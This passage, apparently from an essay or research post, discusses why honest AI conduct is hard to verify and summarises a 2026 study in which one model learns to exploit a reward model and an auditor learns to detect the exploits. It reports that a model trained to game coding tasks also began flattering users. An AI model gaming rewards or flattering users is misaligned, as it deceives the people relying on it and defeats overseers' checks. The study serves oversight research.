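
Conduct is harder to check because honest behaviour often leaves no short proof. A prover can show that a plus sign is blue by pointing to it. An honest supplier in the auction can't prove its honesty with a low price and a clean record, because a cheat may have both, and the auditor can't measure the part to settle the question. The simulation records each part's strength, so it can reward the auditor for correct verdicts, but an overseer of real conduct may never find out which of its verdicts were wrong.

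Kirchner and colleagues suggest that skills learned on checkable problems might carry over to problems without known answers, but they trained on only one set of maths problems and didn't test this. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of transfer between tasks. The researchers trained one model to exploit a frozen reward model and another, the auditor, to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. An auditor trained on one kind of task also helped suppress exploits on others. The attacks transferred too. A model trained to game coding tasks began to flatter users more, although its training didn't reward flattery.
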